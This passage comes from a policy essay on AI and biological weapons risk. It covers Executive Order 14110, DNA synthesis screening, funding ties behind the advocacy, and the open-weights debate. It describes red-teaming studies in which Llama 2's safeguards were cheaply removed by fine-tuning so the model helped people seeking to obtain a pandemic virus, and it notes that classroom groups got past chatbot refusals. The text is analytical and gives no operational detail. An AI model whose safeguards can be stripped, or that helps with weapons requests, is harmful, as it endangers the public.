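By 2026 Anthropic wanted the law to require leading developers to test their models, publish summaries of the results and have at least one qualified independent evaluator review them (Quartz, 2026). This would bring critics closer to the evidence they had lacked. Private briefings still continued. The Daily Beast's *Trump launches embarrassing bioweapon reversal after firing researchers* cited a newspaper report of a recent series of briefings on biological risks between OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies.

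### What Anthropic stood to gain and lose

Anthropic had commercial reasons to warn about the risks. It presented itself as the careful AI company, and that reputation is more valuable if customers and officials believe carelessness is dangerous. A warning that AI may soon help people build weapons also advertises how powerful the technology is, and IBJ noted that sceptics had made this point about hype in general. Compulsory testing would probably be easier for a well-funded company than for a small one. Amodei's warnings about openly released models were awkward for competitors such as Meta. At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley questioned him about Google's investment in Anthropic, which press reports had put at $300 million for at least 10% of the company.

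But Amodei also said things that a company interested only in sales would probably have avoided. He told the Senate that current AI systems were showing early signs of danger the same month Anthropic launched Claude 2. He asked for tests that his own products would have to pass, and wrote that strict standards might lead to a "substantial slowdown" in AI development, which "may be a necessary outcome". Anthropic had also paid for expert work that produced uncomfortable results, and added filters to its public model in response.

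These costs make a cynical explanation less plausible, though they were smaller than they look. The slowdown was hypothetical and would have affected Anthropic's competitors too, and Anthropic launched Claude 2 anyway. A sincere company with these incentives might have given much the same testimony as an insincere one. Anthropic's motives therefore don't show whether the warning was right, but they are a good reason not to accept the warning in place of the data. Casagrande's admission deserves more weight because it weakened the case that he and his client had been making. He still had some interest in the outcome, since a consultancy that runs experiments benefits from a call for more of them.

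In July 2023 Amodei told senators that "whatever we do, it has to happen fast", though he also warned them that testing was immature. He described the uncertainty of that period more fully in an essay of June 2026, writing that in 2023 and 2024 it had been unclear what form the risks would take and how best to test for them, so early legislation ran a high risk of being ineffective. The essay doesn't quite contradict his testimony, but its account would have given the senators more reason to hesitate.

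In the 2026 essay he called for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI systems. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would again accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that locked in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Anthropic would answer these critics better by publishing the overall scores from 2023, without the questions, than by assuring them again of its good faith.

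## The biosecurity provisions of the October 2023 executive order

Three months after Amodei testified, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Most of it dealt with subjects other than biology, such as civil rights, visas for AI specialists and the government's own use of AI. The biological provisions required some developers to report to the government, commissioned two studies and changed where federally funded scientists could buy DNA. They did not ban any model or require permission before releasing one.

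### Reporting by developers

Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from companies building "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected a model's trained parameters from theft, and what their red-teaming had found. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the rules applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

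Under the order, owners had to report a computing cluster only if it could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach the general threshold for models in about eleven and a half days and the threshold for biological models in about 17 minutes. A biological model could therefore fall under the rules at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading chatbot.

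The order was untidily drafted. It defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in many contexts, which hardly fits a specialised tool for designing proteins. The duty to report on models also applied to "companies", so university groups that built such tools could argue that it did not cover them.

The reporting requirement mostly burdened the companies it covered with paperwork and the risk of disclosing trade secrets to officials. Commerce could change the thresholds at any time, and a later president could revoke the order. The demonstrations did not support the lower threshold for biological models, because they had tested chatbots. A reporting duty can be justified without proof of uplift, but it does require some reason to think that biological models become more dangerous as developers use more computing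 power, and the order did not give one.

The red-teaming clause was much closer to what Anthropic had been doing. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on "lowering the barrier to entry" for biological weapons. Companies that had run no tests had nothing to send. The tests did not have to compare models with a search engine, so a company could comply by sending officials the kind of evidence that Casagrande admitted five weeks later had a "major shortcoming".

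### The two commissioned studies

The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to report on how AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Defense Department had 120 days to hire the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study AI and biosecurity. These assignments bound only the agencies and required little beyond experts' time. A later president could ignore the reports and would have no restrictions to undo. The assignments are the easiest part of the order to defend because they made sense whether or not AI actually made such weapons easier to produce.

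The instructions could have been better, though, because they didn't require a comparison of people with and without AI. Homeland Security only had to consult experts about what models could do, and the Academies only had to assess how AI could increase biological risks. CSET raised this problem at the time, asking how experts would judge the level of risk "with and without AI tools". Homeland Security also had to recommend rules for training, releasing and publishing models, so a report based on expert opinion could have led to much heavier restrictions than anything in the order.

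In 2024 Homeland Security reported that AI could lower the barriers to biological attacks over time, and recommended more testing and closer work with developers. The order also commissioned a study from the National Academies, which reported in March 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order. The study focused on biological design tools and concluded that they could help to design simple molecules, including toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch, and that nobody had the data to train a tool that could. The AI-designed viruses that Esvelt discussed have since made part of that conclusion out of date. Neither report measured how much a chatbot helps a novice.

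### Screening as a condition of research money

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had 180 days to write a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA. Agencies that fund life-science research then had to require their grantees to buy these materials only from suppliers that followed the framework. The stated reason was that AI could substantially increase the risk of misuse, but the case for screening did not depend on AI having that effect.

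Nucleic acid screening costs more than the studies because suppliers have to pay for software and for staff to examine suspicious orders. It may also delay scientists' work. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) report in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that checking orders by hand was already expensive in 2009, when falling prices left companies with little margin to pay for it.

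The rule bound grantees directly and suppliers indirectly, because a supplier that refused to screen would lose its federally funded customers. It did not cover privately funded laboratories, which do an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. CSET pointed out that it also did not cover a lone attacker with no federal grant. This was an odd gap in an order prompted by fear of AI, because the main worry in 2023 was a novice with a chatbot, and the rule would stop such a person only if suppliers decided to screen all their customers.

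A later president could reverse the screening requirement as easily as the reporting rules, but suppliers that had already bought software and trained staff might have kept screening anyway.

### Did the demonstrations drive the order?

Officials heard the warnings. Casagrande took his test tubes to the White House complex in April 2023, and AI companies promised the White House in July that they would test for biological risks. In September, Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at the RAND Corporation, testified to a Senate panel about catastrophic risks from AI, especially biological ones. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", as Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

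Experts had proposed screening long before the chatbot demonstrations. According to Epstein and colleagues, a federal advisory board recommended in 2006 that the government tie research funding to the use of compliant suppliers. Biden ordered almost exactly this 17 years later.

The more recent history also suggests that the order's screening provisions did not originate with the demonstrations. The health department began updating its voluntary guidance on screening in 2022, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). The paper lists 18 federal actions on screening from 2022 to early 2026, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Six of the 18 came before the order, and three of those date from September and October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One of those three was a letter in which Representative Anna Eshoo urged the White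 House to address biosecurity risks caused by AI. She sent it about six months before Casagrande's visit and seven months before the MIT paper, so neither prompted her concern.

Mehta and Hopkins also credit the coronavirus pandemic with making biosecurity a prominent issue. The order reflects this in a small way, since the National Academies had to send their study to the head of the White House's pandemic office, among others. The pandemic explains well why officials cared about biology in 2023, but less well why they put DNA suppliers into an order about AI.

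The demonstrations are very unlikely to have supplied the idea of screening or the lower threshold for biological models. They more plausibly influenced the red-teaming clause, whose concern about lowering barriers for non-state attackers matches Anthropic's work and Amodei's testimony. Other people were also raising this concern with the White House, including some who were helping to write the order.

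### RAND's part in the drafting

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the government, had helped to draft the order. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised the article in a letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to his summary, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the biological provisions. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Shortly before Biden signed the order, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had said that RAND had assisted with it. A spokesperson later said that Matheny himself had no role in crafting it.

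In his hostile letter, Cruz treats the order as a plan to control speech, but such a plan is hard to find in the biological provisions. He also claims that the order contains all six recommendations from Alstott's September testimony. Even if the match is exact, it does not show who influenced whom. Alstott may have persuaded the drafters, or he may have recommended to the Senate what he already knew was in the draft.

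Much of the suspicion concerns money. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October, the month of the order. The three grants total $26 million, all for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic, and in September Matheny joined the trust that oversees the company.

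RAND told Politico that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis, that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* examined similar ties between Biden officials and CSET, which Matheny founded and Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Ben Buchanan, a White House AI adviser with ties to CSET, replied that he had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". CSET's funding is relevant to weighing its favourable view of the biosecurity provisions.

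None of this shows that a donor dictated a clause. People who worry about AI and pandemics tend to give money to, and work for, organisations that share the worry, so the same facts would exist even if everyone were sincere. Politico also reported that both supporters and critics of the network partly blamed the government's shortage of technical staff for its influence. The advisers did not get everything they wanted. Matheny had publicly recommended licences for advanced AI, and Alstott had circulated a licensing proposal, but the order required only reports.

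The proposal's date matters more here than the money. In an email of 19 April 2023, seven weeks before the MIT paper, Alstott said he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff. At least some of the people who later shaped the order were therefore already committed to strong rules. They would probably have pressed for biosecurity provisions without the classroom exercise, although a vivid example may have made their case more persuasive.

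There is good evidence that officials heard the warnings. The warnings probably helped bring biology into an AI order, but the evidence for this is circumstantial. The evidence that the order would have had no biosecurity provisions without the warnings is very weak, because too many other people wanted similar provisions.

The best evidence on this question would be dated drafts of section 4, especially with the memos that explained each change. The causal claim would be much stronger if a provision appeared just after a briefing and the memo cited that briefing, and weaker if the memos cited the pandemic or the old advisory report instead. RAND could publish the text it sent. The Presidential Records Act generally closes White House papers to public requests for five years after a president leaves office, so researchers may have to wait until January 2030 to see them.

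### The case for using a policy window

If screening was a good idea anyway, perhaps it does not matter much that the alarm behind it in 2023 was based on thin evidence. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments act when three conditions coincide: people are paying attention to a problem, specialists have already worked out a solution, perhaps years earlier, and the politics is favourable. The opportunity ends when the politics changes or attention moves elsewhere.

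The earlier history of screening fits this account fairly well. In 2006 a British reporter used an invented company name to order a fragment of a dangerous virus's DNA, and the federal advisory board called for mandatory standards the same year. According to Epstein and colleagues, an interagency group preferred voluntary guidelines, which would be easier to update and would not need a regulator, and the government did not issue them until 2010. The problem was recognised and a solution had been proposed, but there was not enough political support to make screening mandatory.

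Mehta and Hopkins argue that the three elements have since come together. In their account, reconstructed pathogens, the pandemic and AI drew attention to the problem, years of voluntary practice produced a workable solution, and both parties and much of the industry came to support rules. On this view, an adviser who had wanted screening for a decade would have been foolish to miss the opportunity in 2023 by waiting for a controlled study.

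The count of 18 actions is weaker support than it looks, because it includes letters, reports and bills that never passed. It shows that many people were paying attention, but Congress did not pass a screening law.

The argument also assumes that the policy window should be used for this problem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden administration's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, told Politico that Congress was likely to act on AI only once before losing interest. "And if you only have one shot, what do you do?" he asked. He thought that advocates of catastrophic risk were using up Congress's attention on speculation while existing AI systems were already harming people.

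Justifying screening by pointing to AI also creates a risk for people who want screening. It gives opponents of AI regulation a reason to attack the measure, which may disappear along with the AI policy around it. The announcement of OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI. An adviser in 2023 could have separated the two by putting screening in its own order on biological research, but that might have taken longer, and the measure might never have reached the president's desk.

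### After the revocation

Events at first seemed to support the window argument. OSTP published its framework on 29 April 2024, almost exactly on schedule. Grantees were due to start buying only from compliant suppliers on 26 April 2025, after 18 years of recommendations.

Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, three months before the funding requirement was due to begin. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting requirements, and Congress did not replace them. The screening framework was a separate document and survived, but Mehta and Hopkins say the revocation called its standing into question. On 5 May, nine days after the funding requirement was due to begin, Trump signed Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. Among other things, it directed OSTP to revise or replace the framework and to plan for research done without federal funding, according to the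 Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

OSTP had 90 days to produce the new framework. It took 18 months.

This delay is some evidence against the idea that screening fell because of its link to AI. In his May order on risky laboratory research, Trump sought stronger enforcement of screening than Biden had. Screening therefore had a new justification unrelated to AI, but it still stalled. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that the administration largely stopped paying attention to biosecurity, while Mehta and Hopkins point to cuts in the health department's staff and budget. In Kingdon's terms, the solution was still available, but officials had turned to other issues.

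The new administration did not reject the AI justification either. The biosecurity section of its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, six months after the revocation, called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen. The plan also called for government testing of advanced models for national security risks. In a later briefing for Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) credited both presidents' orders with building momentum, though it was promoting a screening bill and so had reason to make the support sound broad (ARI 2026). The link to AI may have made Biden's framework easier to overturn without making screening itself unpopular.

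The delay still had a downside. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warned that "policy whiplash" between administrations would weaken companies' incentive to invest in screening, and urged Congress to put the requirement into law. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to do so. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to make DNA suppliers screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Because the duty would fall on suppliers, screening would also apply to buyers who have no federal grant.

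FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter supporting a screening law. The letter's signatories included DNA makers, Nobel laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The DNA makers' support is more telling than the AI executives', because most of the burden of complying would fall on DNA suppliers.

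The administration's July 2026 policy on high-risk research placed few restrictions on AI developers. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that some categories of research were "too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy covers laboratory work that would make or modify a dangerous agent from a computer-generated design. But it does not prohibit purely computational research unless an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern, is involved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Biden had sought to identify who was training large biological models, whereas the new policy mostly applies only once someone tries to make what a model has designed.

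The White House issued OSTP's replacement for the screening framework on 5 November 2026. Federally funded researchers will have to buy DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, calls the policy workable and stronger than the 2024 version. NIST will test the screening software instead of relying on suppliers' assurances, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, nearly two and a half years after Biden's requirement was due to start.

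Specialists' reactions were favourable but guarded. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relayed comments they had given to *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do the work. Esvelt welcomed the policy but regretted that it covered only federally funded scientists. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks too.

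As in 2023, the rule therefore does not cover a lone attacker without a grant. A future president can also still revise it. Neither the Cotton and Klobuchar bill nor a similar one in the House had become law by mid-November 2026. NTI wants the Congress that opens in January 2027 to merge the two bills and extend screening to every supplier and customer.

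## The dispute over open-weight models

DNA screening costs suppliers money, and a reporting rule means some paperwork for developers. Restricting the release of a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, is a much bigger sacrifice because outsiders use open weights to check models for flaws, build products and do research without depending on a few large companies. In autumn 2023 several researchers argued that developers should restrict releases even though some of these benefits would be lost. Much of their biological evidence came from the MIT classroom exercise and Anthropic's red-teaming.

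Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, made the fullest case for restricting open release. Several of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They accepted that open release had brought substantial net benefits so far, but expected that some models in the near future would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards or train it further, and the developer cannot make people install a corrected version. They suggested releasing models in stages and giving researchers supervised access. Where the stakes were high enough, they wanted governments to enforce limits through measures such as licences, liability and fines.

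Both sides argued that the other's preferred policy would be hard to reverse. A company can never withdraw a model's weights after releasing them, but it can release a withheld model later, which is a good argument for a short delay. 1a3orn, who had criticised the biological evidence, doubted that any delay would be short. In the comments under *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn wrote that temporary rules would be much less worrying, but that regulations almost always tighten. Any research that a restriction prevented in the meantime would also be lost. A restriction on weights therefore needed better evidence than screening did, but in 2023 the evidence for the two was roughly the same.

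### Seventeen people and two versions of Llama 2

*Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, October 2023) described an experiment specifically about open weights. Its nine authors included Esvelt and Soice, who had worked on the classroom exercise.

The team recruited 17 people around Boston through professional networks. They ranged from complete novices to graduate students in synthetic biology, though none of the students specialised in virology. Participants spent one to three hours trying to find out how to obtain a virus that had once caused a pandemic. The researchers chose a virus to which most people now have some immunity, and estimated about a 95% chance that it would fail to spread.

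Each participant questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2 side by side and could also search the web. The "Base" version had Meta's safeguards. Outside developers had removed the safeguards from the "Spicy" version through additional training, and Gopal's team had trained it further on published virology papers. Removing the safeguards cost about $200 and the virology training about $20, whereas Meta spent an estimated $5 million on computing to train the original.

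Participants were told to say that they meant to cause mass death, which a real attacker would be unlikely to do. The researchers reasoned that current safeguards were easy to fool but future ones might not be, so a model that refused blatant requests could stand in for a future model that refused all dangerous ones. Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instruction closely. Base almost always refused these eleven, while Spicy nearly always tried to help. All but one of the participants found Spicy much more useful.

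To score the chats, the researchers had mapped several routes to the virus from public sources and listed the key information for each. No participant collected everything needed for any route, though one came very close. The researchers asked Spicy themselves about each item participants missed, and reported that it could supply the answer every time. But they already knew what to ask and could recognise a wrong reply. They wrote that Spicy could guide someone along the easiest route in 30 minutes "if that user can recognize and ignore inaccurate responses". A novice usually can't, and participants wasted considerable time on false facts and references.

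The experiment compared a model with safeguards to one without, and it showed that removing safeguards makes a model more willing to answer. Nobody worked with a search engine alone, so it could not show whether either version helped people more than the internet did. The checklist came from public sources, so experts could evidently find all of it without a chatbot, but the experiment did not measure how much of it a novice could have found without one.

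Critics raised this at once. They also complained that training Spicy on virology papers made it hard to tell whether the danger came from the model or from the papers. The team posted a second version on 1 November. According to *Propaganda or Science*, the new version added a statement that the virology training had taught the model essentially nothing, but reported no test of Spicy before and after that training.

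1a3orn concluded from the new statement that if later training on virology adds nothing, a developer could leave virology out from the start and release the model safely. That conclusion is too strong, because $20 worth of training is weak evidence of what a determined group could achieve with a larger budget. But the researchers had left themselves open to the argument by adding a claim they had not tested.

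### Making developers insure against catastrophe

Gopal and colleagues proposed making developers liable rather than imposing a ban. They thought that if a terrorist used a model with its safeguards removed to start a pandemic, the law would probably hold whoever had removed them responsible, and not the original developer. They compared AI developers to the owners of nuclear power plants, who must pay for damage from an accident regardless of fault. Under their proposal, a developer that released a model's weights, or let someone steal them, would be liable for any catastrophe the model contributed to, above a set number of deaths or amount of damage. Developers would have to carry insurance, and those that did not would face severe criminal penalties.

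This scheme is attractive because legislators would not have to decide how dangerous a model is. Insurers would want good tests because they would have money at stake, so a developer could lower its premium by showing that its model had no useful biological knowledge.

But the insurers would need an estimate of how much a model raised the risk, which the experiment had not provided. If a pandemic would cause $1 trillion of damage, a model that raises the annual chance of one by one in a million adds an expected loss of $1 million a year. If it raises the chance by one in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million a year. Nobody in 2023 could say which figure was closer for Llama 2 or its successors, and insurers that can't estimate a risk tend to charge a great deal or refuse to cover it. 1a3orn argued that a similar rule in 1995 would have prevented the release of almost all open-source software,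 and called the proposal "an effective ban". If insurers had priced for the worst case, it would have been a ban for small developers, at least.

The proposal also covered only models whose weights were no longer under the developer's control, so the developer of a closed chatbot would owe nothing if an attacker bypassed its safeguards. This limit makes sense only if closed models are much safer, and the classroom exercise had suggested that they weren't in 2023.

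### The substitution and blocker principles

*Propaganda or Science*, published by 1a3orn at the start of November 2023, set out two conditions that any case against open models based on biological risk should meet. The substitution principle requires evidence that models can or will provide information that people could not easily get elsewhere. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder is pointless if an encyclopedia explains it. The blocker principle requires evidence that a lack of information is a significant part of what stops attackers. The main obstacle to making an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

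Together these come close to asking for marginal risk, and no published work in 2023 satisfied either of them. Both need some care, though.

The difficulty with the substitution principle is the word "easily". One commenter replied that small inconveniences put many people off, so a tool that removes them could add risk even if every fact was already public. Gopal and colleagues similarly wrote that a chatbot's value lay in tutoring and in helping people quickly judge whether an idea was feasible. In response to this kind of argument, 1a3orn imagined a world in which search engines arrived only in 2020. Worried researchers there could have written almost the same paper about search, and few people would have thought it enough to outlaw search engines. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks convenience alone justifies a ban, but it does not show that convenience is harmless. Search engines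 may also have made attacks slightly easier, and society accepts that because they are so useful.

The blocker principle is right as well, but 1a3orn explained it with misleading arithmetic, arguing that if knowledge makes up only 0.1% of the difficulty of producing a weapon, a chatbot can remove only 0.1% of it. But the chances of getting through each stage multiply, so removing a smaller obstacle can still matter a great deal. If only 10% of would-be attackers could find the right information, a perfect tutor would make success ten times as likely, however hard the laboratory work was. If 95% could already find it, the tutor would make almost no difference. Neither side had data on how many people fail for lack of information.

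They had to argue from experience instead. A co-author of the Llama 2 paper wrote in the comments that a beginner in a synthetic biology laboratory mostly needs to ask which protocol to use, and seldom how to hold a pipette. A chatbot can answer such questions as well as a senior student can. Another commenter, with a degree in molecular biology, thought that anyone able to follow such complicated instructions could find them without a chatbot.

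### Where GovAI's citations led

1a3orn then traced every biological citation in the GovAI paper. According to the essay, Seger and colleagues cited the classroom exercise twice, as evidence that models could help people develop biological weapons and could reduce the expertise needed for dangerous research. They also cited Sandbrink's overview and a statement from a meeting on biosecurity and AI, both of which cited the exercise. Sandbrink had left open how much better chatbots were than search engines at teaching this material. Seger and colleagues also cited Anthropic's summary and a newspaper article about Amodei's testimony, both based on the same unpublished red-teaming.

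The five sources relied largely on two pieces of evidence, neither of which had a control group. Readers naturally count each citation as a separate reason to believe a claim. If five independent studies each doubled the odds that a claim was true, they would raise the odds 32-fold. Two such studies would raise them only fourfold, no matter how many papers repeated the results. The exercise and the red-teaming probably each justified less than a doubling of the odds.

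The essay's summary, that everything apart from Anthropic's evidence "ultimately rests on" the classroom exercise, was also a little too sweeping. The GovAI paper also cited OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, which did not depend on the exercise, though they did not measure uplift either. 1a3orn had treated the paper as representative of the field partly because AI policy specialists had praised it, but a commenter pointed out that all four of those specialists were among the paper's co-authors.

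One co-author replied that the essay was right to criticize both the quality of the biological literature the paper cited and how strongly the paper made its case. Nobody in the discussion pointed to a controlled study that 1a3orn had missed.

Several readers objected that 1a3orn had attacked a claim the GovAI paper never made. Seger and colleagues wrote that current models arguably fell short of the "critical threshold" for the most extreme risks. One commenter quoted a footnote in which they denied that existing models were already too risky and declined to predict how risky the next generation would be. They asked developers to assess each model and withhold it if the risks outweighed the benefits.

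1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but found the paper inconsistent about it. Seger and colleagues advised policymakers in the main text that it was "prudent to assume" that the next generation could pose extreme risks. That advice can be consistent with the footnote, since people can prepare for something they don't predict. But an official would probably remember the advice and miss the disclaimer in the footnote.

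Some advocates were less careful about the difference. When one commenter insisted that nobody serious thought current models were dangerous, another replied that one of the Llama 2 paper's authors had apparently just said that releasing the model had harmed everyone on Earth.

### The charge against Open Philanthropy

The most serious accusation in *Propaganda or Science* was about money. Most of the organisations and researchers in the citation trail had received grants from Open Philanthropy, which had also funded RAND. By 1a3orn's figures, SecureBio had received about $1.4 million, the think tank behind the biosecurity meeting $500,000, Sandbrink $77,000 and GovAI at least $5 million. The Center for AI Safety, which had cited the exercise in its own paper, had received at least $4 million. These grants add up to about $11 million, though 1a3orn gave the total as "at least tens of millions".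 Gopal and colleagues also named Open Philanthropy as their funder.

1a3orn offered two explanations. Open Philanthropy might have wanted to learn whether open models were dangerous and, through an oversight, funded experiments that could not answer the question. Or it might have wanted, and got, science just good enough to cite in a footnote of a paper calling for a ban.

An employee of another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy replied that in a year and a half the funder had asked it to work on something specific only once. The employee also noted that Open Philanthropy had funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher had written the paper 1a3orn cited as evidence that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. Another reader blamed a habit of deference among AI researchers who knew little biology and had taken headline results at face value.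 1a3orn accepted that an explanation involving less intent was reasonable and made the essay's ending more tentative.

The evidence does not support the claim that Open Philanthropy bought a conclusion. It had funded work that pointed to the opposite conclusion, and RAND was already running a controlled study that could have found no uplift. It was also not quite fair to write that such research would "always" give the same result whatever the truth, because the chatbots in both exercises could have produced nonsense. In the Llama 2 experiment, the researchers reported that every participant fell short.

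A funder can shape a field without dictating anything. If most grants go to people who already worry about a danger, they will review each other's drafts and cite each other's papers, and fewer of them will ask the questions a sceptic would start with.

### What Llama 2 can show about its successors

A co-author of the Llama 2 paper answered 1a3orn at length, agreeing that a search-only group would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed including one beforehand, decided against it "for various reasons", and was now considering whether to add one. The co-author also accepted that the paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but maintained that its main claim, which was about future models, still stood because better models would act as cheap experts. The co-author invited anyone who doubted this to bet that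 language models would have almost no effect on ordinary biological research over the next three to ten years.

1a3orn suggested that open models might speed up cures for several cancers, and that this would outweigh even a hundred attacks like the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. This compares the benefits of future models with the dangers of 2023 models. A model that could help cure cancer would probably know enough biology to help some attackers too, and a pandemic could kill far more people than the letters did. But if a model speeds up all biology equally, defenders also benefit, and expecting general progress is not evidence about whether attackers would gain more.

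The experiment supports some of these claims better than others. It is good evidence that people can strip the safeguards from future open-weight models, because they did it cheaply with Llama 2 and the process did not depend on that model being weak. Developers might one day invent safeguards that survive such tampering, but nobody had a reliable method in 2023.

The experiment offers much less support for the claim that future models will contain enough knowledge to help a novice get a weapon. Gopal and colleagues proposed to extrapolate from Llama 2's performance, but one measurement cannot show a trend. If the team had also tested the smaller versions of Llama 2 that Meta had released and added a search-only group, it could have seen whether larger models helped people more and how far the largest was from being more useful than a search engine. A forecast based on two or three models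 would still have been shaky, but others could have checked it against the next model.

The researchers wrote in their abstract that releasing the weights of advanced models "will trigger" the spread of knowledge sufficient to acquire pandemic agents. Their experiment did not establish that. Their colleague explained in the comments that the team might have made the same case without an experiment, but policy audiences would have found it less clear. That is an understandable reason to stage a demonstration, but it is also a reason to label it as an illustration, because readers assume that an experiment was meant to find something out.

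Another SecureBio employee wrote that biosecurity researchers often have evidence they think is too dangerous to publish, and that critics who ignore this will misunderstand the field. The employee added that people who rely on a secret example can still be wrong if they have misread it. The employee also wanted a new version of the study that included a group that used no chatbot. 1a3orn replied that people who want laws based on secret information should be "absolutely above reproach" in the reasoning they do make public.

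A different objection came from a commenter who thought both sides were looking at the wrong technology. Gopal and colleagues had written that, apart from one virus that is hard to obtain, the scientific literature did not yet describe any that were particularly likely to start a new pandemic if released. If so, an attacker would have to invent one, and the commenter concluded that governments should restrict biological design tools that could do this and leave general chatbots open. That conclusion holds only while the literature describes no others, and Esvelt worried that scientists would keep identifying such viruses and publishing them.

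### Marginal risk and the Commerce Department

In February 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a framework for comparing the risk with and without open models. Under it, analysts first describe the threat, the risk that exists without open models, and the defences already in place. They then give evidence of the risk that open models add, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state their assumptions and uncertainties.

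Gopal and colleagues describe the threat clearly and acknowledge that the information was already public. However, they do not measure the added risk, and they say little about whether better DNA screening could contain the danger at a lower cost than restricting models.

Under the framework, a chatbot has to add risk beyond search engines and textbooks, and an open model also has to add risk beyond closed ones. The 2023 demonstrations conflict on the second point. All three groups in the classroom exercise got past their chatbots' safeguards, so a novice who wanted help hardly needed an open model. The Llama 2 experiment avoided this problem because it rested on the assumption that closed models would eventually refuse every dangerous request, which would make open weights the obvious way round the refusals. 1a3orn doubted that closed models could do this, because most questions about laboratory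 work sound innocent when asked one at a time.

Biden's executive order had told the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open weights. One commenter on *Propaganda or Science* saw this as a possible step towards a ban and thought it "quite possible" that within two years the government would outlaw open models more capable than GPT-4 because of the biological risk.

The department published its report in July 2024 and did not recommend restrictions. It compared open models with closed ones and with other existing technology, as Kapoor and colleagues had urged. It judged the evidence insufficient either to justify limits on open weights at that time or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, assess it against set indicators of risk and be ready to act if the danger grew. No ban followed within the two years.

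## The controlled studies that followed, 2024 to 2026

By July 2024, when the Commerce Department reported, RAND and OpenAI had each compared people who used a chatbot with similar people who had only the internet. Neither found a statistically significant difference. In the summer of 2025, a nonprofit called Active Site made the same comparison in a working laboratory, and its main result was also null. These were the studies critics had wanted in 2023, but all three were too small to detect a moderate effect.

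### RAND's planning exercise

Mouton, Lucas and Guest's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* reported on a RAND study in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers. RAND wrote four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company, and gave each scenario to three teams. One of the three had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot. RAND used two chatbots, identified only as A and B. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan. RAND wanted every team to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew chatbots, so the participants were not novices.

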